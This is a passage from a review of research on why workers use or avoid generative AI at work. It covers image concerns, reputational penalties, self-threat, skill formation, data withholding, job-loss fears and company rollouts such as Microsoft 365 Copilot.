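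In the end, no employer saw the information about AI use. The university's ethics committee worried that it could harm workers, so Almog asked those in the Public groups whether to leave it out. About 30% said yes, and he removed it for everyone.

### Workers who marked down AI use themselves

The workers may have misjudged the specialist, who had instructions to care only about accuracy. To find out whether workers would penalise AI use themselves, Almog asked 93 rehired workers from the Public groups to score 20 real profiles of other rehired workers. Each profile gave the person's accuracy and how often they had switched to the AI's answer. A higher score made someone more likely to become the scorer's partner, and the scorer earned 25 cents for each image the partner got right in the next session, so scorers had a financial reason to favour the most accurate people.

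On average, an extra percentage point of accuracy raised a person's score by 1 point, and an extra percentage point of AI reliance lowered it by 0.36. By these weights, someone who got 70% right and switched on a tenth of the images would score about 62, while someone who got 80% right and switched on half of them would score about 58. AI reliance had a statistically significant effect on the scores given by 70 of the 93 scorers, and it lowered the scores in 69 of those cases.

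A small penalty might be reasonable, because accuracy over 50 images depends partly on luck and a person who scores 80% with few switches must have a good eye. But the next session would include the same AI, and in the first session every worker had done better with its help than without. The scorers had also just worked through a session knowing that someone would see their AI use, which may have taught them to see it as a fault.

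### A model of when to switch

*Barriers to AI Adoption* includes a simple model of the choice workers faced. In it, *p* is a worker's confidence in their first answer, and κ is the AI's confidence in its own, meaning the chance that the AI is right. When the two answers differ and the evaluator sees only accuracy, the worker should switch to the AI's answer whenever *p* is below κ.

Suppose the evaluator also sees switches and dislikes them. Let λ be the penalty for one switch, measured in correct answers. If three switches lower a worker's score as much as one mistake, λ is 1/3. Switching raises the chance of a correct answer by κ − *p* but costs λ, so it pays only when κ − *p* is greater than λ. In other words, the worker switches when

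*p* < κ − λ

The rehired workers' scores imply a λ of 0.36, or roughly 1/3. With κ at 0.85, the cutoff falls from 0.85 to about 0.52:

| Worker's confidence in the first answer | AI use private | AI use visible | Accuracy lost because AI use is visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Switch | Switch | None |
| 60% | Switch | Keep | 25 points |
| 80% | Switch | Keep | 5 points |
| 90% | Keep | Keep | None |

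A worker who is 60% sure of an answer keeps it even though the AI's answer is 25 percentage points more likely to be right. The worker knows the AI's answer is better but gets a higher score by not switching, because the evaluator marks down workers who switch.

The 85% figure is too high for this purpose, however, because it covers all the images, and workers had a choice only on the ones where they and the AI disagreed, about 47 in every 100. Of the 85 images the AI got right, at most 53 could be ones on which they agreed, so it was right on at least 32 of the 47 disagreements, or 68%. The AI also got about 29 more images right than the workers' first answers did, and that whole difference must come from the disagreements. Since two different answers can't both be right, the AI was right on at most 38 of the 47, or 81%, which would leave the workers right on the other 9.

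A disagreement should also lower the worker's confidence. Someone who is 60% sure and meets an AI that is right 85% of the time can't keep believing both figures, because they add up to more than 100%. If wrong answers are equally likely to fall in any of the other 15 categories, the AI's answer has about a 70% chance of being right after the disagreement, and the worker's has about a 19% chance. Keeping the first answer then lowers the chance of being right by 51 percentage points instead of 25. That is more than the penalty of 33 points, so a worker who made this calculation would switch even with the evaluator watching. Under the model's assumptions, workers don't make this calculation because they know too little about how the AI reaches its answers.

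The results suggest that workers who avoided the AI to impress the specialist would have lowered their scores, if the specialist judged as the rehired workers did. The Public groups' reliance fell by 4.3 points and their accuracy by 2.7, so they lost 0.63 of a correct answer for each switch they gave up. At the rate the rehired workers used, the penalty for making that switch would have been only 0.36 of a correct answer. Workers who avoided the AI may have expected a harsher penalty, or not realised how much accuracy they were giving up.

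### The same reaction with no money at stake

The Upwork workers had a practical reason to care what the specialist thought, because a second job depended on it. Almog (2025) removed that reason in an earlier experiment, reported in *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*. He recruited 220 Americans through Prolific and gave them the same kind of task, with the same 85% accurate AI. Each received $7, plus $5 if their final answer to one randomly chosen image was correct.

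All participants had to join a video call of a minute or two at the end, in which Almog told them whether they had won the bonus. With a random half, he would also go over how often they had switched to the AI's answer and compare this with the average. His opinion of them could not affect their pay, and they had no reason to expect to meet him again.

| | Ordinary call | Call that reviewed AI use |
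|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer, all images | 44.0% | 39.5% |
| Final answer correct | 80.9% | 78.2% |
| Felt uncomfortable about the call | 27 of 110 people | 42 of 110 people |

Freelancers' reliance on AI and their accuracy fell by almost the same amounts whether they expected a short conversation with a stranger or evaluation by a specialist who could influence a job offer. Some people therefore seem to avoid AI because they are embarrassed to be seen using it, whether or not it has other consequences. An employer who promised that AI use would never affect pay or promotion might remove only part of the worry.

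The samples and incentives differed, so the prospect of more work may still have affected the Upwork freelancers despite the similar results. The participants had also agreed in advance to a video call, which probably excluded the shyest people.

In the Prolific experiment, the fall in AI use came almost entirely from participants who were not white. Reporting this result, Almog warned that image concerns could put minority workers at a disadvantage. His larger Upwork experiment found no such difference, so the first result may well have been chance. Neither experiment found a difference between men and women, even though participants in the Prolific study appeared on video. These results don't support the idea that embarrassment explains why fewer women use AI.

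### Overriding an algorithm to look skilled

The model takes the penalty λ as given. Weitzner's (2024) *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* explains how such a penalty can arise even if managers have nothing against algorithms. In his theory, a worker and an algorithm each make a forecast. The manager sees the algorithm's forecast, the forecast the worker submits and, later, the true outcome. Skilled workers forecast better than the algorithm and unskilled workers forecast worse, but only the workers know whether they are skilled.

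Suppose half of the workers are skilled. Skilled workers are right 80% of the time, the algorithm 70% and unskilled workers 60%. The company would do best if skilled workers always used their own judgement and unskilled workers always followed the algorithm. Skilled workers would then disagree with the algorithm in 38% of cases, and unskilled workers never would. Anyone who overrode it, even wrongly, would prove they were skilled. Before the outcome was known, a manager would think someone who followed it had only a 38% chance of being skilled (0.62 ÷ 1.62).

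This arrangement cannot last, because unskilled workers would start overriding the algorithm to look skilled. Weitzner finds a stable outcome in which they do so some of the time, which makes forecasts worse. He also predicts that they will do it more when the algorithm is less accurate. Overriding it then does less damage, and looks more like a sign of skill because skilled workers disagree with the algorithm more often.

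The theory fits a workplace where managers want to know who is worth keeping. It fits the Upwork job less well, because the AI was more accurate than any of the workers, so overriding it could not show that someone was better. The workers may have carried over a habit from jobs where independent judgement impresses people.

Erlei and Meub (2024) tested a related idea in *Reputation-Driven Adoption and Avoidance of Algorithmic Decision Aids in Credence Goods Markets*, using online markets where clients could not tell how good an expert was, as with a doctor or a car mechanic. Their first experiment had 300 participants in groups of six, with three experts competing for three clients. One expert in each group diagnosed problems correctly 75% of the time and the other two 50%. After ten rounds, experts could rent an algorithm that raised their accuracy to as much as 90% if they used it properly.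 Clients saw who had rented it and paid those experts a little more.

The better experts were much less likely than the worse ones to rent the algorithm. In other groups, experts could instead pay the same amount to improve their own accuracy, and better and worse experts were equally likely to do so, which suggests that the better experts were not simply unwilling to spend money. A second experiment found the same difference in renting, but only when clients had further rounds in which to learn who was good. The difference came from better experts who thought clients would see renting the algorithm as a sign of low ability.

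Erlei and Meub's result is useful independent evidence, because Almog's own two experiments used the same kind of task. But Erlei and Meub's experts were deciding whether to adopt a tool at all, and avoiding it was not clearly a mistake. For a client who knew that an expert was one of the better ones and charged honestly, the extra accuracy was worth about as much as the higher price.

### What the freelancers' job leaves out

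Almog thinks image concerns are probably stronger in ordinary jobs than in a half-hour job for a stranger, since managers judge people on more than accuracy and may take AI use as evidence of how well they do other tasks. But these concerns could be weaker where managers know their staff well or use AI themselves.

In the specialist's information, each switch showed both that a worker had used the AI and that the worker had changed their first answer. People may dislike having anyone see them change their mind, whether the correction came from an AI or a person. The experiments had no group that received the same advice from a person, so they do not show how much of the effect is specific to AI.

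The freelancers in the Upwork experiment could not avoid seeing the AI's answers or hide when they switched answers, so the experiment measured how much they relied on the AI, not whether they chose to use it. An office worker with a chatbot on their phone can follow its advice without telling anyone. Visibility matters most for software that keeps a record, such as a hiring system that logs every time a recruiter overrules its ranking. It may also affect whether people start using a tool. Almog cites research on taxis in Senegal, where digital payments spread more slowly because they left data that others could see, though the drivers worried about their contracts, not their image.

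### When being seen to use AI is an advantage

In some workplaces the evaluator likes AI use, which makes λ negative and raises the cutoff above κ. If λ is −0.1 and κ is 0.85, the cutoff is 0.95, so a worker who is 90% sure of their own answer replaces it with an AI answer that is 85% likely to be right. The evaluator's preference lowers accuracy in this case as well, because it leads workers to rely too much on AI.

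Some employees respond to pressure to show that they use AI. Hale (2026) reports in *Workers feel pressure to use AI and show off to bosses* that people exaggerate how much AI has helped them. In *When Less Is More*, Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied a company that required 200 AI queries a month and found that 31% of the queries were repeated or unrelated to work. What people disclose may also depend on the audience. In *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (2026), some people would tell colleagues, but not clients, that they used AI, and one lecturer would not tell AI enthusiasts in the department about a failed experiment with it.

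Following an algorithm can also protect a person from blame. Almog cites a study by Alex Albright which suggests that judges may use recommendations this way when a decision turns out badly. A judge who releases a defendant on the algorithm's advice can point to that advice if the defendant commits another crime, but a judge who overruled the algorithm cannot.

He also describes a more encouraging case from child protection, where staff decide whether to send an investigator to a family. Managers encouraged them to consult an algorithm together in team meetings and trained them to recognise what information they had that the algorithm lacked, such as details of the call reporting the family. Their decisions improved. Everyone in the meetings could see who was using the algorithm, but using it was part of the job. Because the staff received both training and their managers' approval, the training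 may have mattered more.

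## Fear of losing competence, standing or a job

The freelancers in Almog's experiments used AI less because someone would see them using it. Even when nobody minds workers using AI, a tool that works well may make them feel less capable, wipe out their lead over colleagues, or leave them with weaker skills and a less secure job.

### Help that nobody requested

Psychologists use the term *self-threat* for an experience that challenges someone's view of themselves as capable and independent. Harari and Amir ran two vignette experiments to test whether help from AI has this effect. In a vignette experiment, people respond to a described situation whose details vary at random.

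In the first, 761 full-time American workers imagined preparing a client presentation. Some read that they had asked ChatGPT for ideas. Others read that a message from ChatGPT had popped up, offering to work on ideas if they uploaded the data. Two more groups read the same stories about a colleague named Taylor. The second experiment had 571 workers and an imaginary assistant inside PowerPoint, which helped when asked, offered help and waited for permission, or produced a draft without asking. Participants rated their self-threat, with statements such as "Makes me question my competence", and their willingness to accept the help, both from 1 to 7:

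| Helper | How the help came about | Self-threat | Willingness to accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colleague | Requested | 1.83 | 6.24 |
| Colleague | Unrequested offer | 2.83 | 5.46 |
| ChatGPT | Requested | 2.37 | 5.43 |
| ChatGPT | Unrequested offer | 2.70 | 4.91 |
| PowerPoint assistant | Requested | 2.47 | 5.38 |
| PowerPoint assistant | Unrequested offer | 2.93 | 4.88 |
| PowerPoint assistant | Unrequested draft | 2.84 | 5.08 |

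Unrequested help increased self-threat in both experiments. Waiting for permission made no significant difference, so asking "Would you like me to proceed?" may not make people feel less threatened.

The effects were small, and average self-threat stayed well below the middle of the scale. Whether the help was requested explained less than 1% of the variation in self-threat for ChatGPT and about 2% for the PowerPoint assistant, compared with 7% for the colleague, Taylor. People therefore disliked uninvited help from Taylor at least as much as uninvited help from the AI tools. ChatGPT differed in that people found its help more threatening than a colleague's even when they had asked for it.

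Harari and Amir argue that self-threat made people less willing to accept help, but their estimates suggest it was only part of the reason. In the first experiment, each extra point of self-threat was associated with a 0.42-point drop in willingness. An unrequested offer of help from ChatGPT raised self-threat by 0.33 points, which would account for about 0.14 of the 0.52-point fall in willingness. The rest could be due to annoyance at the interruption or a wish to stay in control.

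Participants also never saw the help they were accepting or refusing. A real worker can look at the draft, and a good draft may make up for the irritation. Reactions to one imagined message cannot show how people would react to the hundredth real one, and Harari and Amir acknowledge that they measured intentions, not use. Many developers keep GitHub Copilot switched on even though its suggestions appear without a request. Still, workers such as Thuy Pisone, who is proud of making her own slides, might prefer an assistant they could set to help only when asked.

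### Top performers and a tool for everyone

People who are better than their colleagues at a task have another reason to be wary of AI tools. *More to Lose* (SimanTov-Nachlieli, 2024) reports five experiments on whether these high performers would support an AI tool that everyone could use.

In the first experiment, 209 students guessed people's weights from photographs. They then received made-up, randomly assigned feedback that they had done well or about average compared with others. Before the next round, they read that everyone might get an AI system with exceptional ability. Of the students who thought they were ahead, 24% did not want it, compared with 11% of the others. About seven of the 26 high-ranked students who said no explained that they might lose their lead. One wrote, "I don't want the bad ones to be good."

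High performers might simply think they do not need help. To separate this from rank, SimanTov-Nachlieli told 810 employees both how many guesses they had got right (60% or 80%) and how they compared with others. The AI was right 90.5% of the time, so everyone stood to gain. A high rank lowered their recommendation of the AI by 0.6 points on a nine-point scale, and a high score lowered it by 0.3. The third experiment used the photographs again, the fourth asked people about a real task from their own jobs, and the fifth asked them to imagine being programmers. The table shows average support for the AI on a seven-point scale:

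| Experiment | High performers | Average performers |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Students, photographs | 4.92 | 5.39 |
| 2. Employees, photographs | 5.33 | 5.81 |
| 3. Employees, photographs and bonuses | 5.18 | 5.94 |
| 4. Employees, a task from their job | 5.15 | 5.39 |
| 5. Imagined programmers, rankings expected to change | 5.48 | 5.82 |
| 5. Imagined programmers, rankings expected to stay the same | 5.91 | 5.62 |

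The last two rows are the best evidence that standing matters, because SimanTov-Nachlieli randomly varied what participants read about future rankings. High performers became keener on AI than lower performers once they expected to keep their lead.

An employer could rarely promise this honestly, since less experienced workers often gain most from AI. In Brynjolfsson and colleagues' study of support agents, AI raised output by 36% for the bottom fifth and not at all for the top fifth. If a top agent solved three problems an hour and a bottom agent solved two, those effects would cut the top agent's lead from 50% to 10%. Workers seem to expect this. In Humlum and Vestergaard's first survey, twice as many workers thought ChatGPT would save experts less time than other workers as thought it would save experts more.

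A smaller lead may also mean lower pay. *Generative AI and Occupational Entry Barriers* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2026) models what happens when AI lowers the expertise needed to enter an occupation. Workers there become more productive but less scarce, and their wages rise or fall depending on which change is larger. UX Tigers, a commentator's website, reports that two UCLA researchers studied 2.26 million Upwork contracts and found that credentials and reputation now count for less in hiring.

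High performers in all five experiments still supported the AI on average, and the differences were small. SimanTov-Nachlieli asked participants whether everyone should have the tool, not whether they would use it themselves. A top salesperson might argue against a company licence but use a chatbot at home. Fear of losing standing therefore better explains why a respected employee would speak against a rollout than why one would never open the tool.

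### Learning a skill with AI's help

For workers who are still learning, the tool that helps them most today may stop them from becoming experts. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested this with 52 software engineers who did not know Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, describes them as mostly junior, although more than half had at least seven years of coding experience.

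The engineers had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio. A randomly chosen half could use an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could write both programs in full. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on the ideas they had just used. They knew the quiz was coming, but had been told to work as fast as they could.

The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the others averaged 67%, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, perhaps because the engineers without AI had made more errors and had to fix them. The AI group finished only about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance.

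Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked:

| How they used the assistant | People | Minutes | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let it write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then let it write everything | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it find and fix their errors | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Had it write the code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 | 86% |
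| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |

The 12 people in the last three rows averaged about 69% on the quiz, as good as the group without AI, while the 12 in the first three averaged about 33%. Engineers who let the assistant write everything finished two and a half minutes faster than those who asked only about concepts, but scored 26 points lower. The groups are tiny, though, and the engineers chose how to work, so those who asked for explanations may have been more interested or more able from the start. They also took the quiz only minutes later, so it didn't measure what anyone would remember after a month on the job.

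AI can improve learning too. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students who had used AI to study scored about a quarter of a standard deviation higher on a test taken without it, and kept a smaller advantage a week later. Some of the advantage on the first test may reflect cheating, because students who had studied with AI were more likely to break the test's rules.

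*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review, suggests how both results can be right. In trials it describes with 1,222 people, AI help lowered later performance without AI by 0.42 standard deviations, mainly among those who had asked for solutions instead of hints. In the experiments where AI improved learning, people who asked it for explanations gained more than those who had it write text. These comparisons also depend on how people chose to use AI. So does the one in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), in which people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 11% fewer per minute without it than those who had not.

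None of these experiments tested whether fear of losing skills keeps people from using AI. That fear could also lead workers to use AI, since they may see using it as a skill worth learning. WashU's *Research highlights who wins, loses in AI-influenced job market* describes a December 2025 survey of nearly 2,000 Americans. Whether respondents saw AI as a way to learn something useful for their career predicted adoption better than how much they expected it to raise their productivity.

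### Records that could train a replacement

Workers may also worry that their own work will teach an AI system to replace them. Companies can train such a system on support chats, screen recordings or documents that show how their best staff work. *Labor as Capital* (Cullen, Li and Li, 2025) studied how people react when they learn that companies can do this.

The researchers recruited 1,039 full-time American workers through Prolific in early 2025 and showed each person one of two short videos. Both videos explained that AI could handle customer calls, expense reports and slides, but only one added that AI could learn these tasks from records of people doing them. Since both groups heard what AI could do, any difference between them came from hearing about the records.

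People who learned about the records were more reluctant than the other group to document their work, demonstrate it on camera, accept more monitoring or share work-related messages and AI prompts from personal accounts. They scored 35% higher on an index of this reluctance. They were also more likely to say they would work more slowly or avoid monitored systems, but that difference was not statistically significant.

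In a later version of the study, with 971 people, participants had to give up money to refuse, rather than just say they would refuse an employer. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI* reports that 41% of those who had learned about the records turned down a $10 bonus for letting AI train on their past survey answers, compared with 25% of the others. Many Prolific users earn part of their income from surveys, so an AI that answers surveys could take some of their work.

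Both versions measured whether people would share what they know, not whether they would use AI. The two can be connected, since a company chatbot may keep a record of every question an employee asks. About 60% of the workers in the first version said their personal AI accounts held information relevant to their jobs. Some employees may prefer those accounts to the company's chatbot to avoid leaving such a record, but Cullen and colleagues did not test that.

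### Fear of job loss and reasons for not using AI

Many American workers think they could lose their job to AI. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026), in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, surveyed about 25,000 workers between December 2024 and March 2026. The workers' average estimate of their chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years was 20%. More than half of those who did not use AI at work put the chance below 5%, while a minority gave much higher figures.

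Gallup's February 2026 survey covered a longer period and more kinds of technology. It found that 18% of workers thought new technology was likely to eliminate their job within five years, up from 15% in 2025 (O'Brien and Sanders). Answers also depend on whose job the question is about. In a Fox News poll in March, about six in ten voters expected AI to destroy more jobs than it created, but seven in ten employed voters had little or no concern about their own jobs.

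The American surveys behind these figures asked how likely job loss was, while Humlum and Vestergaard's Danish survey asked why people would not use ChatGPT for a task. That difference may explain why the Danish workers rarely gave such fears as a reason, since someone can expect AI to take their job and use it anyway. Scott Segal, a social worker in Virginia, told O'Brien and Sanders that AI could soon replace him, but he uses it regularly at work and has asked chatbots to help him plan his retirement savings.

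Gallup asked both kinds of question in the same survey, and fear of job loss was again one of the less common reasons for not using AI, so the difference in questions probably explains most of the conflict. Timing may explain some of it, since Humlum and Vestergaard ran their survey only a year after ChatGPT came out. However, Gallup's figure rose by just three points in a year of rapid progress in AI.

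Hartley and colleagues found that people who used AI at work put their chance of losing their job to it at 25%, compared with 18% for non-users, which is the opposite of what we would expect if fear generally kept people away from AI. Among users, each extra ten hours of use a week was associated with an estimate 3.2 percentage points higher, even when the researchers compared people in similar occupations. Those who used AI for programming or mathematics tended to be more afraid than those who used it for writing. Hartley and colleagues think people become afraid by watching AI do the central part of their job. Fear may still put some people off, but it evidently does not stop many others.

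Fear of replacement also varies by occupation. In Denmark, customer support workers were about four times as likely as lawyers to give it as a reason for holding back. Hartley and colleagues found no statistically significant effect of AI on layoffs or job advertisements in the occupations most exposed to it, though they cite other studies that found losses among young and entry-level workers. Freelancers have more reason to worry. *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026) tracked spending by thousands of companies from 2021 to 2025 and found that they were using AI to replace workers hired through online marketplaces.

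### When holding back is in the worker's interest

Cullen and colleagues use a model with two periods to show why a worker might withhold knowledge. In the second period, the worker's pay is

γ × (θ − α)

or zero if α is larger than θ. Here θ is what the worker can produce, and α is what the company could produce without them, using an AI trained on records from the first period. The worker's bargaining power, γ, is the share they get of the difference.

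Suppose θ is 100 and γ is one half. Without AI, the worker and the company each get 50 a year. If the worker shares everything they know and the resulting AI could produce 60 alone, their pay in the second year falls to half of 40, or 20. In the third row of the table, the worker sees this coming and can withhold knowledge at no cost:

| | Worker, year 1 + year 2 | Company, year 1 + year 2 |
|---|---|---|
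| No AI | 50 + 50 = 100 | 50 + 50 = 100 |
| Worker shares everything, unaware of the AI | 50 + 20 = 70 | 50 + 80 = 130 |
| Worker knows about the AI and shares nothing | 0 + 50 = 50 | 0 + 50 = 50 |

The worker in the third row ends up with less than the unaware worker but still has a reason to withhold. The two sides agree on the first year's pay before the work begins, so sharing would not raise that pay and would cost the worker 30 the next year. The company expects the worker to withhold, so it pays nothing for the first year. Both would be better off if the company could make a binding promise not to train AI on the records. Real workers cannot withhold everything without drawbacks, so their losses and the company's would be smaller.

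Withholding knowledge also protects a worker less when colleagues know the same things. If their records already make the AI worth 60, and adding one more person's records would raise that to 62, that person saves only 1 in pay by keeping quiet. A specialist who alone knows how to handle a difficult client has much more to protect. But refusing to use a chatbot may protect even the specialist very little if the company can learn the same things from emails and recorded calls. In the first version of the study, 70% of workers said their employer monitored their communications.

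A junior engineer has a different reason to do some work by hand. The employer may want a program today, but the engineer needs to be able to fix one next year. This is a good reason not to have AI write everything, but not a reason to avoid it altogether, since the engineers who asked it only about concepts did about as well on the quiz as those without it. A top performer gains from opposing a tool only if that keeps it from colleagues, because once colleagues have it, refusing to use it makes the top performer's lead shrink faster.

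Of the workers who had learned about the records, 70% wanted the right to sell their own data for AI training. In the model, that right gives each worker a reason to share, but it can leave all of them worse off because the company can use one worker's records to bargain down another's pay. Cullen and colleagues find that if workers own the records together and bargain as a group, both they and the company do better than they would without AI.

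## Company rollouts with training, encouragement and mandates

Workers who worry about their skills or jobs may still use AI if their employer makes it easy or insists on it. Employers have tried licences, training, encouragement from colleagues and managers, and usage targets. The evidence on licences is the strongest, because researchers have given them to randomly chosen employees and recorded what those employees did on their computers. The evidence on encouragement comes mostly from comparing people who already differed, and the evidence on targets is weaker still.

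### Microsoft 365 Copilot in 66 firms

Microsoft 365 Copilot adds a generative AI assistant to Outlook, Word, Teams and other office programs. In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) studied 7,137 workers at 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. Each firm could buy only 300 licences at the time, and agreed to distribute at least 50 by lottery among workers it had recruited for the study. Half the workers in the study got a licence. Nobody had to use Copilot, and the researchers followed both groups for six months through records that Microsoft's programs keep automatically.

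About nine in ten licence holders tried Copilot, but the average holder used it at least once in only 41% of weeks. Weekly use peaked at 55% when workers first got access and settled at about 37% in the last two months.

Average use ranged from 6.3% of weeks at one firm to 75% at another, although all 66 had wanted to be early adopters. The researchers tested how well different facts about workers predicted their use:

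| What the researchers knew | Share of the variation in use it explained |
|---|---|
| The worker's industry | 4.5% |
| The worker's earlier habits in email, meetings and documents | 11.8% |
| The worker's firm | 25.6% |

Dillon and colleagues suspect that firms differed in their training and management, but they had no data on either. Firms also chose which workers entered the lottery. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper on 56 of the firms, reports that most kept their highest-priority workers out because half of the entrants would not get Copilot. Two firms with identical training could therefore have had different rates of use. Differences between colleagues at the same firm accounted for three-quarters of the variation in use, so even a perfect company policy might leave many people not using the tool.

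### Less time on email but not in meetings

Copilot changed some kinds of work much more than others. In the table, a regular user is someone who used it in at least half of the weeks:

| | Average before the study | Effect of getting a licence | Effect of regular use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours a week on email | 11.7 | −1.3 | −3.6 |
| Hours a week in Teams meetings | 5.2 | no clear change | no clear change |
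| Hours from start to finish of a document with several authors | 288 | −42 | −73 |
| Hours from start to finish of a document with one author | 158 | no clear change | no clear change |

Dividing the two email figures shows that a licence turned about 36 in 100 workers into regular users. The 3.6 hours is probably too high because it assumes that only regular users saved time. If 100 licences saved 129 hours a week, and the 64 other workers saved half an hour each, the 36 regular users would have saved about 2.7 hours each.

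The size of the saving also depends on how time is measured. The companion paper counted only the time a message was open for reading, and found that a licence saved 12 minutes a week. *Shifting Work Patterns* counted whole email sessions, including pauses of up to 15 minutes between messages, so a worwho answers everything in one block will record less time than one who returns to the inbox every ten minutes. Regular users did group their email into fewer sessions, so some of the measured saving may not reflect faster work, although they did benefit from almost four more hours a week without interruptions.

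Workers used Copilot more in Teams than in any other program, mostly to summarise meetings, yet they spent as long in meetings as before. Dillon and colleagues think this is because one person can change how they handle email, but shortening a meeting requires others to agree. Suppose ten people meet for an hour, and AI summaries would let them finish in half the time. If only one of them has Copilot, the other nine still need the full hour, and the most that person can do is leave early. Licence holders did arrive late or leave early slightly more often.

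Workers finished documents with several authors faster, which can still fit this explanation because a lead author can use Copilot to catch up on colleagues' edits without coordinating with them. Workers did not become the lead author of noticeably more documents, a change that would have required a new division of work.

Another possibility is that Copilot made meetings more useful, so teams found more to do in them. The companion paper found that meeting time fell significantly at about as many firms as it rose. The researchers also checked whether meetings changed more for workers whose close colleagues had licences too, and found no clear difference. But this was a weak test, because even in the better-supplied half of the sample, an average of only 37% of close colleagues had a licence.

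An experiment with 515 startups supports the view that firms must change how work fits together. Buteau describes it in *AI adoption fails when firms cannot map it to work*. All the startups were in a three-month support programme and had access to the same AI models and training, but the randomly chosen treatment group performed better. Buteau attributes the difference to how well firms could map AI onto their work.

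### Training

In Denmark, workers who passed up a large time saving most often said they needed training. In a November 2025 survey, Hashim, Kosar and van der Klaauw found that a significant share of American employers provided neither AI tools nor training in how to use them (*Use of Gen AI in the Workplace and the Value of Access to Training*, 2026).

Noy and Zhang's writing experiment is still the clearest randomised evidence that practice with an AI tool increases its use. Trying ChatGPT in the experiment led some people to keep using it at work. A training course may have a different effect, since it takes more time and may have little to do with a person's own tasks.

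Farach, Cambon and colleagues (2026) compared two kinds of training among 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap Inc. in *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration*. One group learned about Microsoft Copilot's features and how to word requests. The other learned to treat Copilot as a "thought partner", giving it background and feedback over several exchanges. Each person then wrote a response to concerns about the company's use of AI, and an AI model graded the response out of 20.

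| | Standard training | "Thought partner" training |
|---|---|---|
| Employees assigned | 194 | 194 |
| Handed in a document | 123 | 87 |
| Average score | 17.3 | 18.1 |
| Perfect scores | 76 | 67 |

The difference in average scores could easily be due to chance. Among people who handed in a document, 77% of the "thought partner" group got a perfect score, compared with 62% of the others. But the researchers chose to compare perfect scores after seeing how many documents had received one. Counting everyone assigned to each group, the shares are 35% for the "thought partner" group and 39% for the others.

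The "thought partner" group also worked in the afternoon, right after a difficult joint exercise, while the other group worked in the morning. The experiment therefore gives little reason to prefer either kind of training. It had no untrained group, so it can't show whether training is better than none.

A much larger trial should give a better answer. Alfaro and colleagues (2026), in *Moving Laggards*, registered a plan to divide about 10,000 employees of a large European bank into four equal groups at random. One gets training, one gets emails with incentives and examples of use, one gets both and one gets neither. This design can reveal whether the two work better together. Suppose employees used AI on this many days a month:

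| | No emails | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 4 | 5 |
| Training | 6 | 9 |

Emails would add one day for untrained employees and three for trained ones. If the bank tested emails without training, it would see only the one-day gain and might wrongly stop using them.

The trial's main measure is the number of messages that employees send to OpenAI's tools. This can show whether people use AI more, but an employee who needs ten attempts to get a good answer will score higher than one who gets it from a single message. The researchers will also look at active days, variety of use and whether employees keep using the tools in the second month. Three of the researchers work at OpenAI, which sells the tools, and three work at the Spanish bank BBVA.

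### Colleagues who already use the tool

People may learn more from a nearby colleague than from a course. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) examined this among Microsoft's software engineers between January and April 2026. The company had just introduced Copilot CLI, an agent that does programming work from typed instructions. Computer records showed who started using it and who kept using it on at least five of the first 14 days.

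| Who had recently used Copilot CLI | Change in odds of trying it | Change in odds of continuing |
|---|---|---|
| At least a quarter of the engineers who shared the same manager's manager | +216% | +66% |
| The engineer's own manager | +82% | +22% |

These are changes in odds, which can sound larger than they are. If an engineer with no such colleagues had a 2% chance of trying the tool in a given week, a 216% increase in the odds would raise the chance to about 6%. But that difference adds up over several months.

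The engineers were not randomly assigned to their coworkers. People in the same part of a company do similar work, so they may all take up a tool because it suits that work. Murphy-Hill and colleagues accounted for seniority, earlier coding activity and differences between large divisions, but acknowledge that they cannot separate the influence of coworkers from the tendency of similar people to work together.

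The Microsoft 365 Copilot study found a much weaker relationship. The share of weeks in which employees used Copilot was less than one percentage point higher when 12% of their close colleagues held a licence than when none did. However, this study counted colleagues with a licence, who may never have opened the tool, while the Microsoft study counted colleagues who had used it.

The factors that lead people to try a tool may not lead them to keep using it. Engineers who had often used an older version of GitHub Copilot had up to 83% higher odds of trying Copilot CLI, but 12% to 15% lower odds of continuing. They could easily go back to the AI assistant they already knew. A company that counted only first uses would have mistaken these engineers for the most likely long-term users.

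Murphy-Hill and colleagues also estimated that engineers who started using Copilot CLI or Claude Code in early January completed 24% more pull requests than they would have without the tools (95% interval, about 15% to 34%), based on the output of engineers who used neither. The gain lasted through April, so it was not just early enthusiasm. But the engineers chose whether to use the tools, and splitting work into smaller pieces raises the number of pull requests. The researchers also work for Microsoft, which owns the maker of Copilot CLI.

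Some employers recruit keen employees to help their colleagues use AI. *The Hidden Demand for AI Inside Your Company* (Alfaro, Cabrales and colleagues, 2026) describes how BBVA relied on a network of staff called "Champions" and "Wizards" to spread good methods, instead of issuing central mandates. BBVA reports that more than half of its employees now use generative AI every week. The bank had no comparable group without Champions, so it is unclear how many would have used it anyway.

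An experiment at another bank can measure this directly. Castro and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI and Technology Adoption in Organizations*, plan to give 40 branches an AI tool for assessing loan applications, along with standard training. Half of the branches, chosen at random, will also get a designated colleague who encourages others and solves problems. They planned to start in September 2026 and to measure the quality of loan decisions as well as use. The trial could therefore show whether people use the tool more without making better decisions.

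### Managers who support AI

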